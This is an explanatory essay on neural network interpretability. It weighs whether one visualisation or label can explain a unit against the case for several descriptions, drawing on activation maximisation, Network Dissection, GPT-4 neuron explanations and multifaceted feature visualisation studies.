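# Whether one visualisation is enough to explain a neuron, and the case for several descriptions

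## What a unit is and what it means to explain one

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "bell pepper", by passing numbers through layers of small calculating elements called neurons. Training determines what each neuron responds to by adjusting the connections between neurons until the network's outputs are mostly right. Nobody chooses this in advance, so interpretability researchers try to work it out afterwards. They often explain a neuron in an image classifier with a single picture that makes it respond about as strongly as it can. They usually explain a neuron in a language model with a short phrase. Critics reply that many neurons respond to several kinds of input, so one picture or phrase leaves out part of what they do. Some also doubt that the neuron is the right thing to describe.

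The approach comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from cells in a cat's visual cortex while showing the animal images on a screen, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, survey the use of this method on artificial networks and call the images that make a cell fire strongly its preferred stimuli. Artificial networks are much easier to experiment on, because a researcher can run a million images through one, record every neuron's response exactly, and compute how that response would change if any one pixel changed.

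### Units, activations and receptive fields

In the simplest case, a unit is one neuron. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and (in many networks) replaces a negative total with zero. The result for an input x is the unit's activation, f(x). Image networks also use convolutional layers, which slide one set of weights across the image and repeat the same calculation at every position. The results form a channel, a map with one activation at each position. Researchers use "unit" for both a single neuron and a whole channel, as Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't trust your eyes*.

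*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron in a language model as one of the intermediate values in a layer's feed-forward part, and counts it as firing when that value is above zero. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a "unit" more broadly as any function that returns a single number for an input, which also includes weighted combinations of neurons.

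The activation of a convolutional unit at one position depends on only part of the image, called its receptive field. If a unit takes input from a window five positions wide, and each of those positions takes input from a window five pixels wide, the unit's activation depends on a patch nine pixels wide. Every further layer widens the patch. In the last few layers of many classifiers, each neuron takes input from the entire previous layer, so its receptive field is the whole image.

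The features that excite a unit change with the size of its patch. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, spent thousands of hours examining individual neurons, mostly in the image classifier InceptionV1. They describe edge and curve detectors in the early layers and detectors for floppy ears or wheels later on. A unit in the second half of the network responds to cars by combining evidence of windows at the top of its patch with evidence of wheels at the bottom, both from units in earlier layers.

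Units in later layers also respond to more varied images. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, compared the different kinds of image that excite the same unit in CaffeNet, an eight-layer classifier whose final layer has 1,000 units, one for each class of object. In the first two layers, they saw no noticeable differences between the kinds. From the third layer on, the kinds differed slightly in rotation, pose and colour, then in the number of objects, and eventually in the whole scene. For example, a close-up of an ostrich's face and a pair of ostriches in the distance could excite the same unit. They picked the published examples by hand to show this variety, so the examples don't show how common it is. But the trend fits what other researchers had reported, and it suggests that whether a unit needs one description or several is mostly a question about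 the later layers.

### Two ways to find what excites a unit

The simpler way is to run a large collection of images through the network, sort them by the unit's activation and look at the top of the list. Researchers commonly inspect the nine top-activating inputs. In their 2016 study, Nguyen and colleagues took the top 1,000 of 50,000 images for hidden units (those before the final layer).

Ranking has the great advantage that every image on the list is real, but Nguyen and colleagues describe several drawbacks in their survey. Somebody has to test each unit on a large dataset, which may lack informative images. A photograph also contains many things at once, so if a unit responds to a bird on a branch, we cannot tell from the photograph whether the bird or the branch caused the response. Finally, somebody has to summarise a long list of images into an account of the unit. Looking only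 at the top nine makes this easier, but all nine may belong to one of several kinds of input that excite the unit.

Activation maximisation builds an image instead of looking for one. The usual formula is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \,\bigl(f(x) - R(x)\bigr)$$

where x is an image, f(x) is the activation of the chosen unit, and R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image looks less like a natural picture. "Arg max" picks out the x for which the bracketed quantity is largest, and x\* is the resulting visualisation.

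In practice the search starts from random noise. The computer works out, for every pixel, whether making it a little brighter or darker would raise f(x) and by how much, then nudges all the pixels accordingly and repeats:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial f(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

The two ε terms set the size of the steps towards higher activation and towards a lower penalty. The procedure is similar to training a network, except that the network's weights stay fixed and the image changes. The search stops after a set number of steps or once the activation is high enough. It climbs to a nearby peak, which may not be the highest.

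Without the penalty R, the method mostly fails, because almost no possible images resemble photographs and a great many of the unrecognisable ones activate a unit very strongly. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the penalty and maximised CaffeNet's "bell pepper" unit, they got a fine-grained pattern that the network classified as a bell pepper but no person would. R steers the search towards pictures a human can interpret. One common choice, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises speckle more than smooth surfaces. Other choices penalise extreme pixel values. Some researchers skip the explicit penalty and blur the image slightly at each step, which has much the same effect.

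The finished picture is a compromise between what excites the unit and what R allows. According to the survey, a strong enough preference for natural-looking images makes it unclear which of the two a given detail came from. The formula also returns only one image, so the result would not show whether a very different image scored almost as high.

Olah and colleagues treat synthetic images and dataset images as complements. Everything in a synthetic image is there because it raised the activation or lowered the penalty, so the image is evidence about what causes the unit to activate. The dataset images show what the unit responds to in ordinary use, and they may include a second kind of input that the synthetic image missed.

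### Three things an explanation can be

Both methods show what excites a unit most. That is one thing people mean by explaining a unit, and it is enough for many purposes, but it doesn't show how the unit responds to other inputs. Suppose one unit's activation is 10 for red peppers, 9 for green peppers and 0 for everything else, while another's is 10 for red peppers and 0 for everything else, including green peppers. An ideal search for the strongest input would return the same red pepper for both. Geirhos and colleagues base their definition of an unreliable visualisation method on this kind of case, in which two units get the same visualisation although they behave differently on the inputs that matter.

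A more demanding goal is to predict the unit's activation on any input, including inputs where it responds weakly or not at all. Oikarinen and colleagues argue for this goal, and describe an explanation as a human-understandable approximation of the function from x to f(x). A description is then faithful if it correctly predicts activations on inputs that were not used to write it. Geirhos and colleagues prove that visualising the maximum can guarantee such predictions only for an extremely small set of functions, and the guarantee requires already knowing a lot about the network.

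Oikarinen and colleagues give a small example in which a description meets one of the two goals but not the other. A unit is shown six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and activates only for the first three. Someone who checks descriptions only against the strongly activating pictures will give full marks to "pet", which is right, and also to "animal", which is too broad because it also fits the other three. If the score is instead the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the unit, divided by the number that do either, "pet" gets 1, "dog" 0.67, "animal" 0.5 and "cat" 0.33.

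The descriptions "dog" and "cat", taken together, pick out the same three pictures as "pet" and would also score 1, so we cannot tell from prediction alone whether one broad description or two narrow ones is the better account.

The predictive standard is hard to meet for real units. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of an older language model, GPT-2 XL, from text that strongly activated each one. They had a model predict the activations from the explanation alone. Feldhus and Kopf report that only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons reached a correlation of 0.8 between predicted and actual activations. Some of that shortfall may be due to the predicting model.

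Explaining a unit can also mean saying what it contributes to the network's output. This can have surprisingly little to do with what excites it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a unit that makes a language model produce words to do with reputation. The effect is easy to state, while the inputs that activate the unit follow no simple pattern. (The unit is not a neuron but a direction found by a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations in terms of a larger set of units.)

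*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports the same split in systematic tests. Descriptions written from strongly activating text did better on tests about inputs, and those written from effects on the output did better on tests about outputs, often by wide margins. Combining the two generally improved results on both. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) found that in vision networks, a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect, so even a perfect description of those activations may explain little of what the neuron does for the network.

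People who disagree about whether a unit needs one description or many often have different goals, and both sides could be right about the same unit. To show what most excites CaffeNet's "bell pepper" unit, one picture of a pepper is enough. To predict how strongly the unit responds to a given picture, several examples would help, because a red pepper on a white background is a poor guide to its response to green peppers on the plant or sliced peppers on a board. To say what the unit contributes to the output, the words "bell pepper" are enough, because its activation is the network's score for that class.

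### One concept in several guises, or several concepts

Some units respond to different-looking versions of the same thing, such as red and green peppers, while others respond to things with nothing obvious in common. The best-known example of the second kind is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. When Olah and colleagues visualised this neuron, they found whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, each recognisable as itself. They therefore reject the idea that it responds to some subtle resemblance between a cat's face and a car's grille.

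A unit's facets are the visibly different kinds of input that excite it, whether or not they share a concept. If they seem to share none, the unit is polysemantic. This distinction affects what a second description would add. The phrase "bell pepper" covers all the facets of the pepper unit, even though a single image does not. For the cat-and-car neuron, neither a single image nor a single phrase covers all the facets, unless the phrase is a list. One proposed cause of such neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, stress that this is still a hypothesis and that polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition.

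It can be hard to tell whether a neuron responds to one concept or several. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) contrasts a neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons with one that responds to dice and poetry, but concedes that the distinction is subjective because nobody has defined precisely what it means for inputs to share a meaning. Nguyen and colleagues found a unit in the sixth layer of CaffeNet that responded to turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks. They suggested that "something underwater" might describe it best, but also considered that the unit might really combine separate concepts, or that their method might have failed to separate the groups. Two further visualisation techniques did not settle the question.

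Papers use the terms "multifaceted" and "polysemantic" differently. The 2016 paper called units "multifaceted" if they fire for many different types of feature, and its main examples were different forms of one concept. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea of the polysemantic neuron to that paper and adds the condition that the features be unrelated. The glossary of *Zoom In* uses "multifaceted" as the umbrella term, covering both a dog-head detector that works from any angle and the neuron that responds to cats and cars.

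Sadeghi (2018), in *Conceptual Content in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, defined "multi-faceted" differently again. She called a neuron in the classifier VGG16 multi-faceted if the 100 images that most strongly activated it came from many object classes. By that definition, a unit that responded to peppers of every colour would be single-faceted. An edge detector would be multi-faceted because it responds to edges in photographs of boats, dogs and kettles, even though a single picture of an edge describes it well. Sadeghi found that multi-faceted neurons were most common in the early layers, whereas Nguyen and colleagues had concluded that neurons become more multifaceted in the later ones. Both findings may well be true, since Sadeghi's is about how many classes a unit responds to and Nguyen and colleagues' is about how many different-looking kinds of image excite it.

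## The case for one visualisation per unit

The practice of giving each unit a single image goes back to *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, a 2009 technical report by Erhan, Bengio and colleagues. They introduced activation maximisation and were surprised to find that one image per unit seemed to be enough. Later researchers replaced the image with an average, a label or a sentence, but most still gave each unit only one description.

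### Why one image seemed to be enough

Erhan and colleagues trained small networks on either handwritten digits (28 by 28 pixels) or patches of natural photographs (12 by 12 pixels). They knew that a search for the input that most activates a unit might produce different images depending on where it started. In that case, they suggested averaging the images, keeping the one with the highest activation, or showing them all.

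They then ran the search from nine random starts. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, and the highest activations were similar. This was surprising because a third-layer unit's activation is a complicated function of the pixels and could easily have many separate peaks. They concluded that the units they tested had a single peak, or at least that the search reliably found the same one, and that displaying it described the unit well.

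The most direct argument for one visualisation is still that searches from different random images often converge on the same picture, as Nguyen and colleagues report in their survey. If nine searches all do, there seems to be little point in showing the other eight results.

The same technical report also contains evidence against relying on one visualisation per unit. For one type of network, Erhan and colleagues could also switch a unit on and generate inputs to match. With photographic patches, the inputs for a given unit all looked alike. With digits, there seemed to be one or two kinds per unit, and their average sometimes looked like two digits on top of each other. When they enlarged the photographic patches from 12 pixels square to 20, activation maximisation no longer converged on a single image. They suspected that their methods had worked only because the smaller images were so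 simple. CaffeNet, the classifier in many later studies, takes much larger images, 227 pixels square.

In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) compared images from four random starts per channel in a network of about that size. The images varied more in later layers, with a large jump between the fifth layer and the sixth. They picked the published examples by hand to show this variation, so we can't tell how many units vary this much. Multifaceted feature visualisation, which starts each search from the average of a different group of photographs, also produces visibly different images for the same unit.

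Some researchers published one image per unit without trying several starts. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) began each search from the same blank image. As far as they knew, they were the first to apply the method to a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They also pointed out that a single image captured different aspects of a class's appearance, which suggests that one image might show all of a unit's facets at once. But such a composite doesn't show whether the unit needs all of the parts or whether any one of them would be enough.

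### A unit that responds to dogs and cars

An invented unit shows how this can go wrong. Let a be the extent to which a dog's face is present in the unit's patch, from 0 to 1, and let b be the same for the front of a car. Suppose the activation is

$$f = \max(0,\; 10a + 9b - 4)$$

A clear dog's face alone gives 10 − 4 = 6, and a clear car front alone gives 9 − 4 = 5. Both together give 15. Either one is therefore enough to excite the unit.

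In activation maximisation without a penalty, adding more dog or more car always raises the total. If the search maximises this total before negative values become zero, as in Erhan and colleagues' work, it will end at a = b = 1 from every start. The resulting patch blends a dog's face with a car's front, a combination that photographs don't show. All the random starts lead to the same image even though the unit responds to two quite different things, so convergence doesn't show that a unit responds to only one kind of input.

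Penalising unnatural images changes the visualisation but doesn't necessarily improve it. Adding the car to the dog raises the activation by 9. If the penalty for the blend is over 9 higher than for a plain dog, and a plain car has the same penalty as a plain dog, then the best image is a plain dog and no longer shows the car. A search that began near a car might stop there, so several random starts could now be informative, if any of them began near a car.

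Ranking photographs can miss the car too. A perfect car scores 5, the same as a dog with a = 0.9. Nine photographs of clearer dogs will fill a top-nine list, and nobody who looks at it will suspect that the unit responds to cars.

Yosinski and colleagues found a real channel with this problem. Their tool displays every channel's activation live while someone moves objects in front of a webcam. One channel in the fifth layer responded most strongly to dogs' faces, but it also responded to flowers on a blanket. Its nine top-activating photographs contained no flowers. Flowers were partly visible in the synthetic images, so in this case activation maximisation gave a better hint than the photographs did.

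### One concept with many looks

Even when very different images excite a unit, they may all be versions of one thing. If so, the solution is a more general description rather than a longer list.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, complained that activation maximisation gives no information about a unit's invariances, the ways an input can change without affecting the activation. They therefore showed the nine top-activating patches for each channel, so showing several images per unit is nearly as old as showing one. Beside each patch they put a picture of the structures in it that had excited the channel. They made this picture by keeping the activation of interest, setting all the others in the layer to zero, and running the network's operations approximately in reverse, back to pixels.

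"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" contains one of the best examples in favour of a single description. The nine image patches for a channel in the fifth layer seemed to have little in common, but the visualisations beside them showed that the channel was responding to the grass in the background. Somebody who had sorted the patches by foreground object would have written several incorrect descriptions of the channel.

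Yosinski and colleagues describe a similar case. The nine top-activating photographs for one channel were all of human faces, but the channel also responded to the faces of a cat and a lion. No single photograph would show that the channel responds to both human and animal faces, but the word "faces" includes both.

As with the bell pepper unit, a phrase works here but a picture doesn't. But no comparable term covers only dogs' faces and flowers. "Living things" includes both, but it would wrongly predict a response to trees and fish.

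### What is lost in an average

Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, tried to put many photographs into one image. For each unit they took the patches that gave at least 70% of its highest activation, up to a limit of 100, and averaged them pixel by pixel. They called the result the neuron feature:

$$NF = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j I_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{a_j}{a_{\max}}$$

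Here I<sub>j</sub> is a patch, a<sub>j</sub> is the activation it causes, and a<sub>max</sub> is the unit's highest activation on any image. Patches that activate the unit more therefore get more weight.

They applied this to VGG-M, an image classifier with five convolutional layers. When a unit's patches were similar in layout, their average was a recognisable picture, such as an edge in the first layer, or a dog's face or a flower in a later one. For other units the average was blurred, and more so the more the patches differed.

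Averaging can also remove what excites a unit. If half of the patches are orange and half are blue, the average is grey. Rafegas and colleagues computed a unit's colour selectivity from its neuron feature, so a unit that responded strongly to both colours but not to anything grey could be scored as indifferent to colour. Averaging would also misrepresent the invented dog-and-car unit. A clear car front would pass the 70% threshold, since 5 is more than 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, but if the dataset had 100 clearer dogs, the average would include no cars. If it did include some, it would be a blur that resembled neither a dog nor a car.

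Rafegas and colleagues offered a different, speculative explanation for the blur. A unit with a sharp average might be close to a localist code, in which one neuron stands for one thing. A unit with a blurred average might belong to a distributed code, in which a layer represents an object through the pattern of activity across many neurons. Such a unit might respond to several shapes, which later units then combine. If they are right, more descriptions of the unit in isolation would not explain its role, which depends on what other units are doing.

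A blurred average image is weak evidence that a unit needs several descriptions. Dogs' faces photographed from many angles would also produce a blurred average, even though "dogs' faces" describes the unit well. Rafegas and colleagues also report a measure that helps a little, the number of ImageNet's 1,000 classes that appear among each unit's top 100 images. For more than half of the units in the fifth layer, that number was below 40. A unit with a blurred average but only a few closely related classes is more likely to respond to one concept in many poses than to a collection of unrelated shapes.

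### From a picture to a label

Words avoid the problem with averaging. People can also check a short description, compare it with descriptions of other units, and produce one for every unit in a network.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the labelling of units. They assembled a dataset called Broden, which has labels for the regions where materials, objects and parts of objects appear, and labels for textures and scenes that apply to whole images. Every pixel also has an automatically generated colour name. For each channel they found the activation level that only 0.5% of positions exceeded, and marked the regions of each image above that level. They compared these regions with the labelled regions for each of 1,197 concepts, using a score called intersection over union:

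$$IoU = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}$$

M is the region where the channel is highly active, and L is the region with the label. As in the "pet" example, the score is the overlap divided by the area that either region covers, here counted in pixels across the dataset. The channel gets the label with the highest score, if that score is above 0.04.

Bau and colleagues knew that one unit might detect several concepts, but they kept only the top label in their analysis. The follow-up paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), did the same. They wanted to know how interpretable whole layers and networks are, and one label per unit let them count the different concepts in a layer and compare the count across networks.

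This let the researchers test whether individual units are worth describing. They replaced the 256 channels in the fifth layer of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, with 256 random mixtures of those channels. The mixtures carried exactly the same information, but the number of distinct concepts that matched at least one unit fell by 80%. This is good evidence that the original units are special, but it doesn't show that each has only one concept, because the count includes only each unit's top-scoring label. If a channel's active region were half on dogs and half on cars, neither label could score above 0.5, and a tiny difference would decide which one the researchers reported.

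*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls the threshold of 0.04 surprisingly low and points out that even the best examples shown scored only about 0.3. If the active region and the labelled region are the same size, a score of 0.04 means that only about 8% of each overlaps with the other. Bau and colleagues had found that changing the threshold altered the number of labelled units but not the ranking of the networks. Scores can also be low because the two regions differ in size. A channel's active region covers only 0.5% of positions, so a concept that covers 5% of them can't score more than 0.1, even if the channel never responds to anything else.

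People's judgements are therefore a more useful check. Bau and colleagues showed raters the 15 patches that most strongly activated each unit and asked whether a phrase described most of them. Among units in the fifth layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did reasonably well in the later layer, but the question was lenient towards single descriptions, because "dog" would pass even if only nine of the patches showed dogs and the other six showed cars.

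### From a label to a sentence

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which writes a free-form phrase and so isn't limited to the concepts in a fixed list. Its training data, according to *DeViL* (2023), consist of over 50,000 descriptions that people wrote of units' 15 top-activating images, with everything hidden except the regions that excited the unit. MILAN then looks for the description d that best fits a new unit's set of images E. *MAMI* (2024) gives the formula:

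$$\text{MILAN} = \arg\max_d \,\bigl[\log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d)\bigr]$$

The first term is high if d is a likely description of these images. The second lowers the score of descriptions that are common for any images. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.3 for these images and 0.1 in general, while "dogs' muzzles" has 0.12 and 0.01. "Animals" is then three times as likely as usual and "dogs' muzzles" is twelve times as likely, so MILAN gives "dogs' muzzles" a higher score. This scoring helps avoid vague descriptions, but MILAN still returns only the description with the highest score.

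The argument from brevity is most persuasive for language models, because they have so many neurons. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* quotes a typical explanation: "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". Readers can search a list of such sentences, whereas nobody could read through the texts that excite so many neurons. A sentence is also easy to revise. OpenAI's summary of the work, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that prediction scores rose when GPT-4 thought up possible counterexamples and then rewrote its explanations based on how the neuron responded. Even so, GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people.

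One description per neuron was still the norm in 2025. Feldhus and Kopf list Bills and colleagues' method, a 2024 method by Dami Choi and colleagues for the language model Llama-3.1 8B, and the 2025 work on output-centric descriptions as methods that assign each neuron a single description. PRISM, also from 2025, is an exception that can give a neuron several descriptions.

Short descriptions are easy to check, but they have done poorly when checked. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-4 explanations in two ways. The first test checked whether a neuron activates on all the texts that refer to the concept in its explanation, and on no others. The second checked whether the neuron plays a causal part in how the model handles that concept. Even the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and the neurons they described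 had little causal effect.

Having only one description may not be the main reason for this, since a description can also be wrong about the one concept it names. But if a neuron responds to two unrelated things, an explanation that names only one of them will fail the first test. A broader explanation may cover both and fail by covering too much else, and Bills and colleagues did notice that their explanations tended to be too broad. "Dog faces or car fronts" is almost as easy to check as "dog faces", so brevity is a good reason to keep a list short but a much weaker reason to always stop at one description.

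### Accidents of the dataset

A defender of single descriptions can also argue that extra ones may reflect the photographs more than the unit. We can find groups in any large set of images. Suppose a unit responds to birds, and the dataset has many photographs of them on branches and at feeders. Sorting the unit's top-activating images would suggest two descriptions, although the unit ignores both branches and feeders. The grass channel shows that other things in a photograph can mislead researchers.

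This is a serious objection to any method that groups images and describes each group. But a single description also depends on the dataset. If we removed most of the clear images of dogs, the top-nine list for the invented dog-and-car unit would fill with cars, and the unit's label would change from "dogs" to "cars" even though the unit stayed the same. In Network Dissection, the list of concepts matters as well, because a unit that responds to something missing from Broden will get a low score no matter how consistently it responds.

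We can test whether a unit needs more than one description by changing the images and measuring its activation. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and found that a channel's activity dropped sharply when the square covered the structure they had identified as its cause. If the same test on the bird images shows that covering the branch makes no difference and covering the bird removes the response, "birds on branches" and "birds at feeders" should become one description. For the dog-and-car unit, a photograph of a car with no dog would still produce an activation of 5, so the car belongs in the description.

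## The case for several images per unit

If a unit responds to both dogs and cars, an obvious way to explain it is to show a picture of each. But it is hard to get activation maximisation to produce the second picture, because searches that start from different random images often produce the same result. The first researchers to get around this problem changed the network rather than the search.

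### Switching off part of the network

In *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015) studied how a classifier represents a class whose members look very different from each other, such as "orange" or "pool table". Their network had five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. Simonyan and colleagues had maximised a class unit in a network of this kind and got a composite of object parts in different styles, scattered over the image. Wei and colleagues thought this happened because the search used every path through the last layers at once.

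At each step of activation maximisation, the change to a pixel depends on the weights along all the paths from that pixel to the class unit. A path counts only if the neurons on it are active. For the last three layers, the calculation is roughly the product

$$W_8 \, m_7 \, W_7 \, m_6 \, W_6 \, m_5$$

where each W is a layer's weights and each m is a mask, a list with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. Ordinarily the current image determines the masks. Wei and colleagues set them instead.

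To choose a mask, Wei and colleagues grouped the images of a class by their activations in the seventh layer, the last one before the class units. The images in a group tended to share a colour, an angle or a scale. Each mask left on only the seventh-layer neurons associated with one group during the search. Different masks produced different pictures of the same class, such as two styles of orange. Nguyen and colleagues later wrote that the method found two facets per class unit, although Wei and colleagues also found three styles of Angora cat.

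They also tried random masks, each with two random starting images. The style of the result changed much more with the mask than with the starting image. This helps explain why Erhan and colleagues' nine random starts revealed so little about how many facets a unit has, since all nine searches used the same full set of paths.

Masks don't always separate facets, though. When Wei and colleagues let only one region of the image at a time influence the "monastery" unit, they got domes at the top, windows in the middle and doors at the bottom. Those are parts of one building, so a single picture could show them all.

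A bigger weakness is that the images come from a masked network, when we want to explain the intact one. Some of the neurons that Wei and colleagues switched off may normally lower the class unit's activation, so an image made without them might excite the unit much less in the intact network. This would be easy to check by running each image through the intact network. Wei and colleagues judged these images by eye, and their only numerical comparison was for a different task, reconstructing photographs from a layer's activations.

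### Starting from groups of photographs

In their 2016 study, Nguyen and colleagues changed the starting image without changing the network. They suspected that when a search starts from noise, different areas of the image become parts of different kinds of pepper, because nothing in the noise determines which kind should appear. Starting from a blurred picture of one kind might be enough to prevent this.

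Their procedure for a class unit in CaffeNet has six steps:

1. Take the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class and record the activations of all 4,096 neurons in the seventh layer for each one.
2. Shorten each list of 4,096 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the combinations of neurons that vary most across the photographs.
3. Place the photographs on a flat map with t-SNE, a technique that puts items with similar lists close together.
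4. Divide the map into k groups with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats. They used k = 10.
5. For each group, average the 15 photographs nearest the centre, pixel by pixel.
6. Run activation maximisation from that average.

The average is only a starting point here, whereas Rafegas and colleagues used it as the final image. Averages of 15 photographs worked better than a single photograph or averages of 50, 100 or 200.

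A hidden unit has no class of photographs to start from, so they used the 2% of the 50,000 validation images, or patches of them, that activated the unit most. They compared these images by the activations in the unit's own layer instead of the seventh layer. They also tried smaller shares, from 0.05% to 0.3%, and saw no improvement.

The results for class units are the best argument for showing several images. The "grocery store" unit gave rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park, and no sensible single picture could combine them. The "bell pepper" unit gave one red pepper on a white background, several red ones, yellow ones, and green ones on the plant or on a cutting board. Each picture also had more natural colours and a more coherent layout than those from earlier methods. Grouping the photographs therefore helps even someone who wants only one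 image, since they can use the one for the largest group.

The network labelled two of the "grocery store" images "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" as the second-ranked label. Many training photographs of grocery stores are close-ups of fruit, so these images probably describe the unit accurately. It responds to rows of fruit even when no shop is visible, which is easy to miss in a picture of a storefront.

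The synthetic images can also show that a group of photographs doesn't match a facet of the unit. One group of pepper photographs showed stuffed peppers, but the search that began from their average did not produce a stuffed pepper. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the unit may give little or no weight to the stuffing. If so, a description based only on the groups of photographs would include a facet that doesn't exist.

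### When the search ignores its starting point

One objection is that the ten images differ only because they started from different images. A search that starts from a green blur may well end with a green image, whatever the unit responds to.

Nguyen and colleagues picked two photographs from different groups, such as ostrich heads against a blue sky and ostriches on a distant plain, and made eight blends that changed gradually from one to the other. They then ran a search from each photograph and each blend. Most of the results clearly belonged to one facet or the other, and hardly any were hybrids. Even a search from a single photograph could change details such as the number of ostriches. We would expect these results if the two facets were separate peaks and the starting image only determined which peak the search climbed.

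There were exceptions. Searches that started from blends of a stuffed pepper and a cut-open one produced whole peppers. One suggestion was that whole peppers are so common in the training data that searches from a wide range of images produce them. With the "fishing reel" unit, the two searches that started closest to a photograph of a fisherman by the water produced close-ups of reels, and the fisherman appeared only from the third image on. Nguyen and colleagues could not explain this.

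In the sixth and seventh layers, the starting image often made no difference. For one sixth-layer unit, searches starting from a white photocopier and from a truck both produced a yellow dog. The same was true of the "something underwater" unit. Its groups of photographs included bells, human faces and trucks as well as turtles and divers, but searches starting from faces or vehicles still produced something like a turtle with goggles. When Nguyen and colleagues mapped which pixels had contributed to the activation, they found rounded outlines in the divers and turtles, and also in a bell, some heads and some wheels. They considered that the unit might simply respond to an outline that vaguely resembles goggles, which would explain the bell where the label "something underwater" does not.

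Even if all ten searches lead to the same picture, the unit may have other facets, as with the invented dog-and-car unit. The "ostrich" unit is a real example. The validation set has only about 50 images per class, so when Nguyen and colleagues took the 1,000 that most activated this unit, about 950 of them had to show something else. Some of the groups consisted of other birds, or mostly of wild dogs, cows and giraffes. The searches that began from these groups often produced ostriches anyway. Those photographs had activated the unit more strongly than 98% of the validation set did, but the synthetic images did not show this.

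The method also can't determine how many facets a unit has, because k-means returns ten groups if k is ten, even if the photographs form two natural groups or none. Nguyen and colleagues set k by hand and called finding the true number an open question. They also hand-picked the hidden units they displayed and didn't test whether ten images predict a unit's activation on new photographs better than one does.

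### Rewarding images for being different

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) get variety without using photographs in the search. They optimise several images at once and add a diversity term that rewards differences between them.

The first step is to summarise each image by its Gram matrix, a table with one entry for every pair of channels in a layer:

$$G_{i,j} = \sum_{x,y} \text{layer}_n[x,y,i] \cdot \text{layer}_n[x,y,j]$$

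Here i and j are two channels, and the sum runs over all positions in the image. An entry is large if both channels tend to be active in the same places. Because the sum discards the positions, the table captures texture and style more than layout. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert took the idea from style transfer, which redraws one picture in the style of another.

The diversity term then compares the tables of every pair of images, a and b:

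$$D = -\sum_{a \neq b} \frac{v_a \cdot v_b}{|v_a|\,|v_b|}$$

Here v<sub>a</sub> is the table for image a, written as one long list, and |v<sub>a</sub>| is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The fraction is the cosine similarity of two lists, which is 1 if they have the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common. The search maximises the unit's activation on all the images plus some multiple of this term. Because of the minus sign, similarity between images lowers that total.

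The ordinary visualisation of a unit in mixed4a, a layer of GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes and edges that curved downwards. With the diversity term, some of the images had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards, which suggested that the unit mostly responds to the texture of fur. The photographs that activated it were consistent with this, and they included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. For this unit, and for one in a later layer that responds to many types of ball, several images led to a better single description.

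The diverse images for unit 55 in the layer mixed4e, the cat-and-car neuron, showed cats, foxes and cars. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* mentions another neuron that responds to both turtle shells and fretted instruments. In the last layer the appendix covers, most of the images were nonsensical collages, and identifying anything in them usually took both diverse images and photographs.

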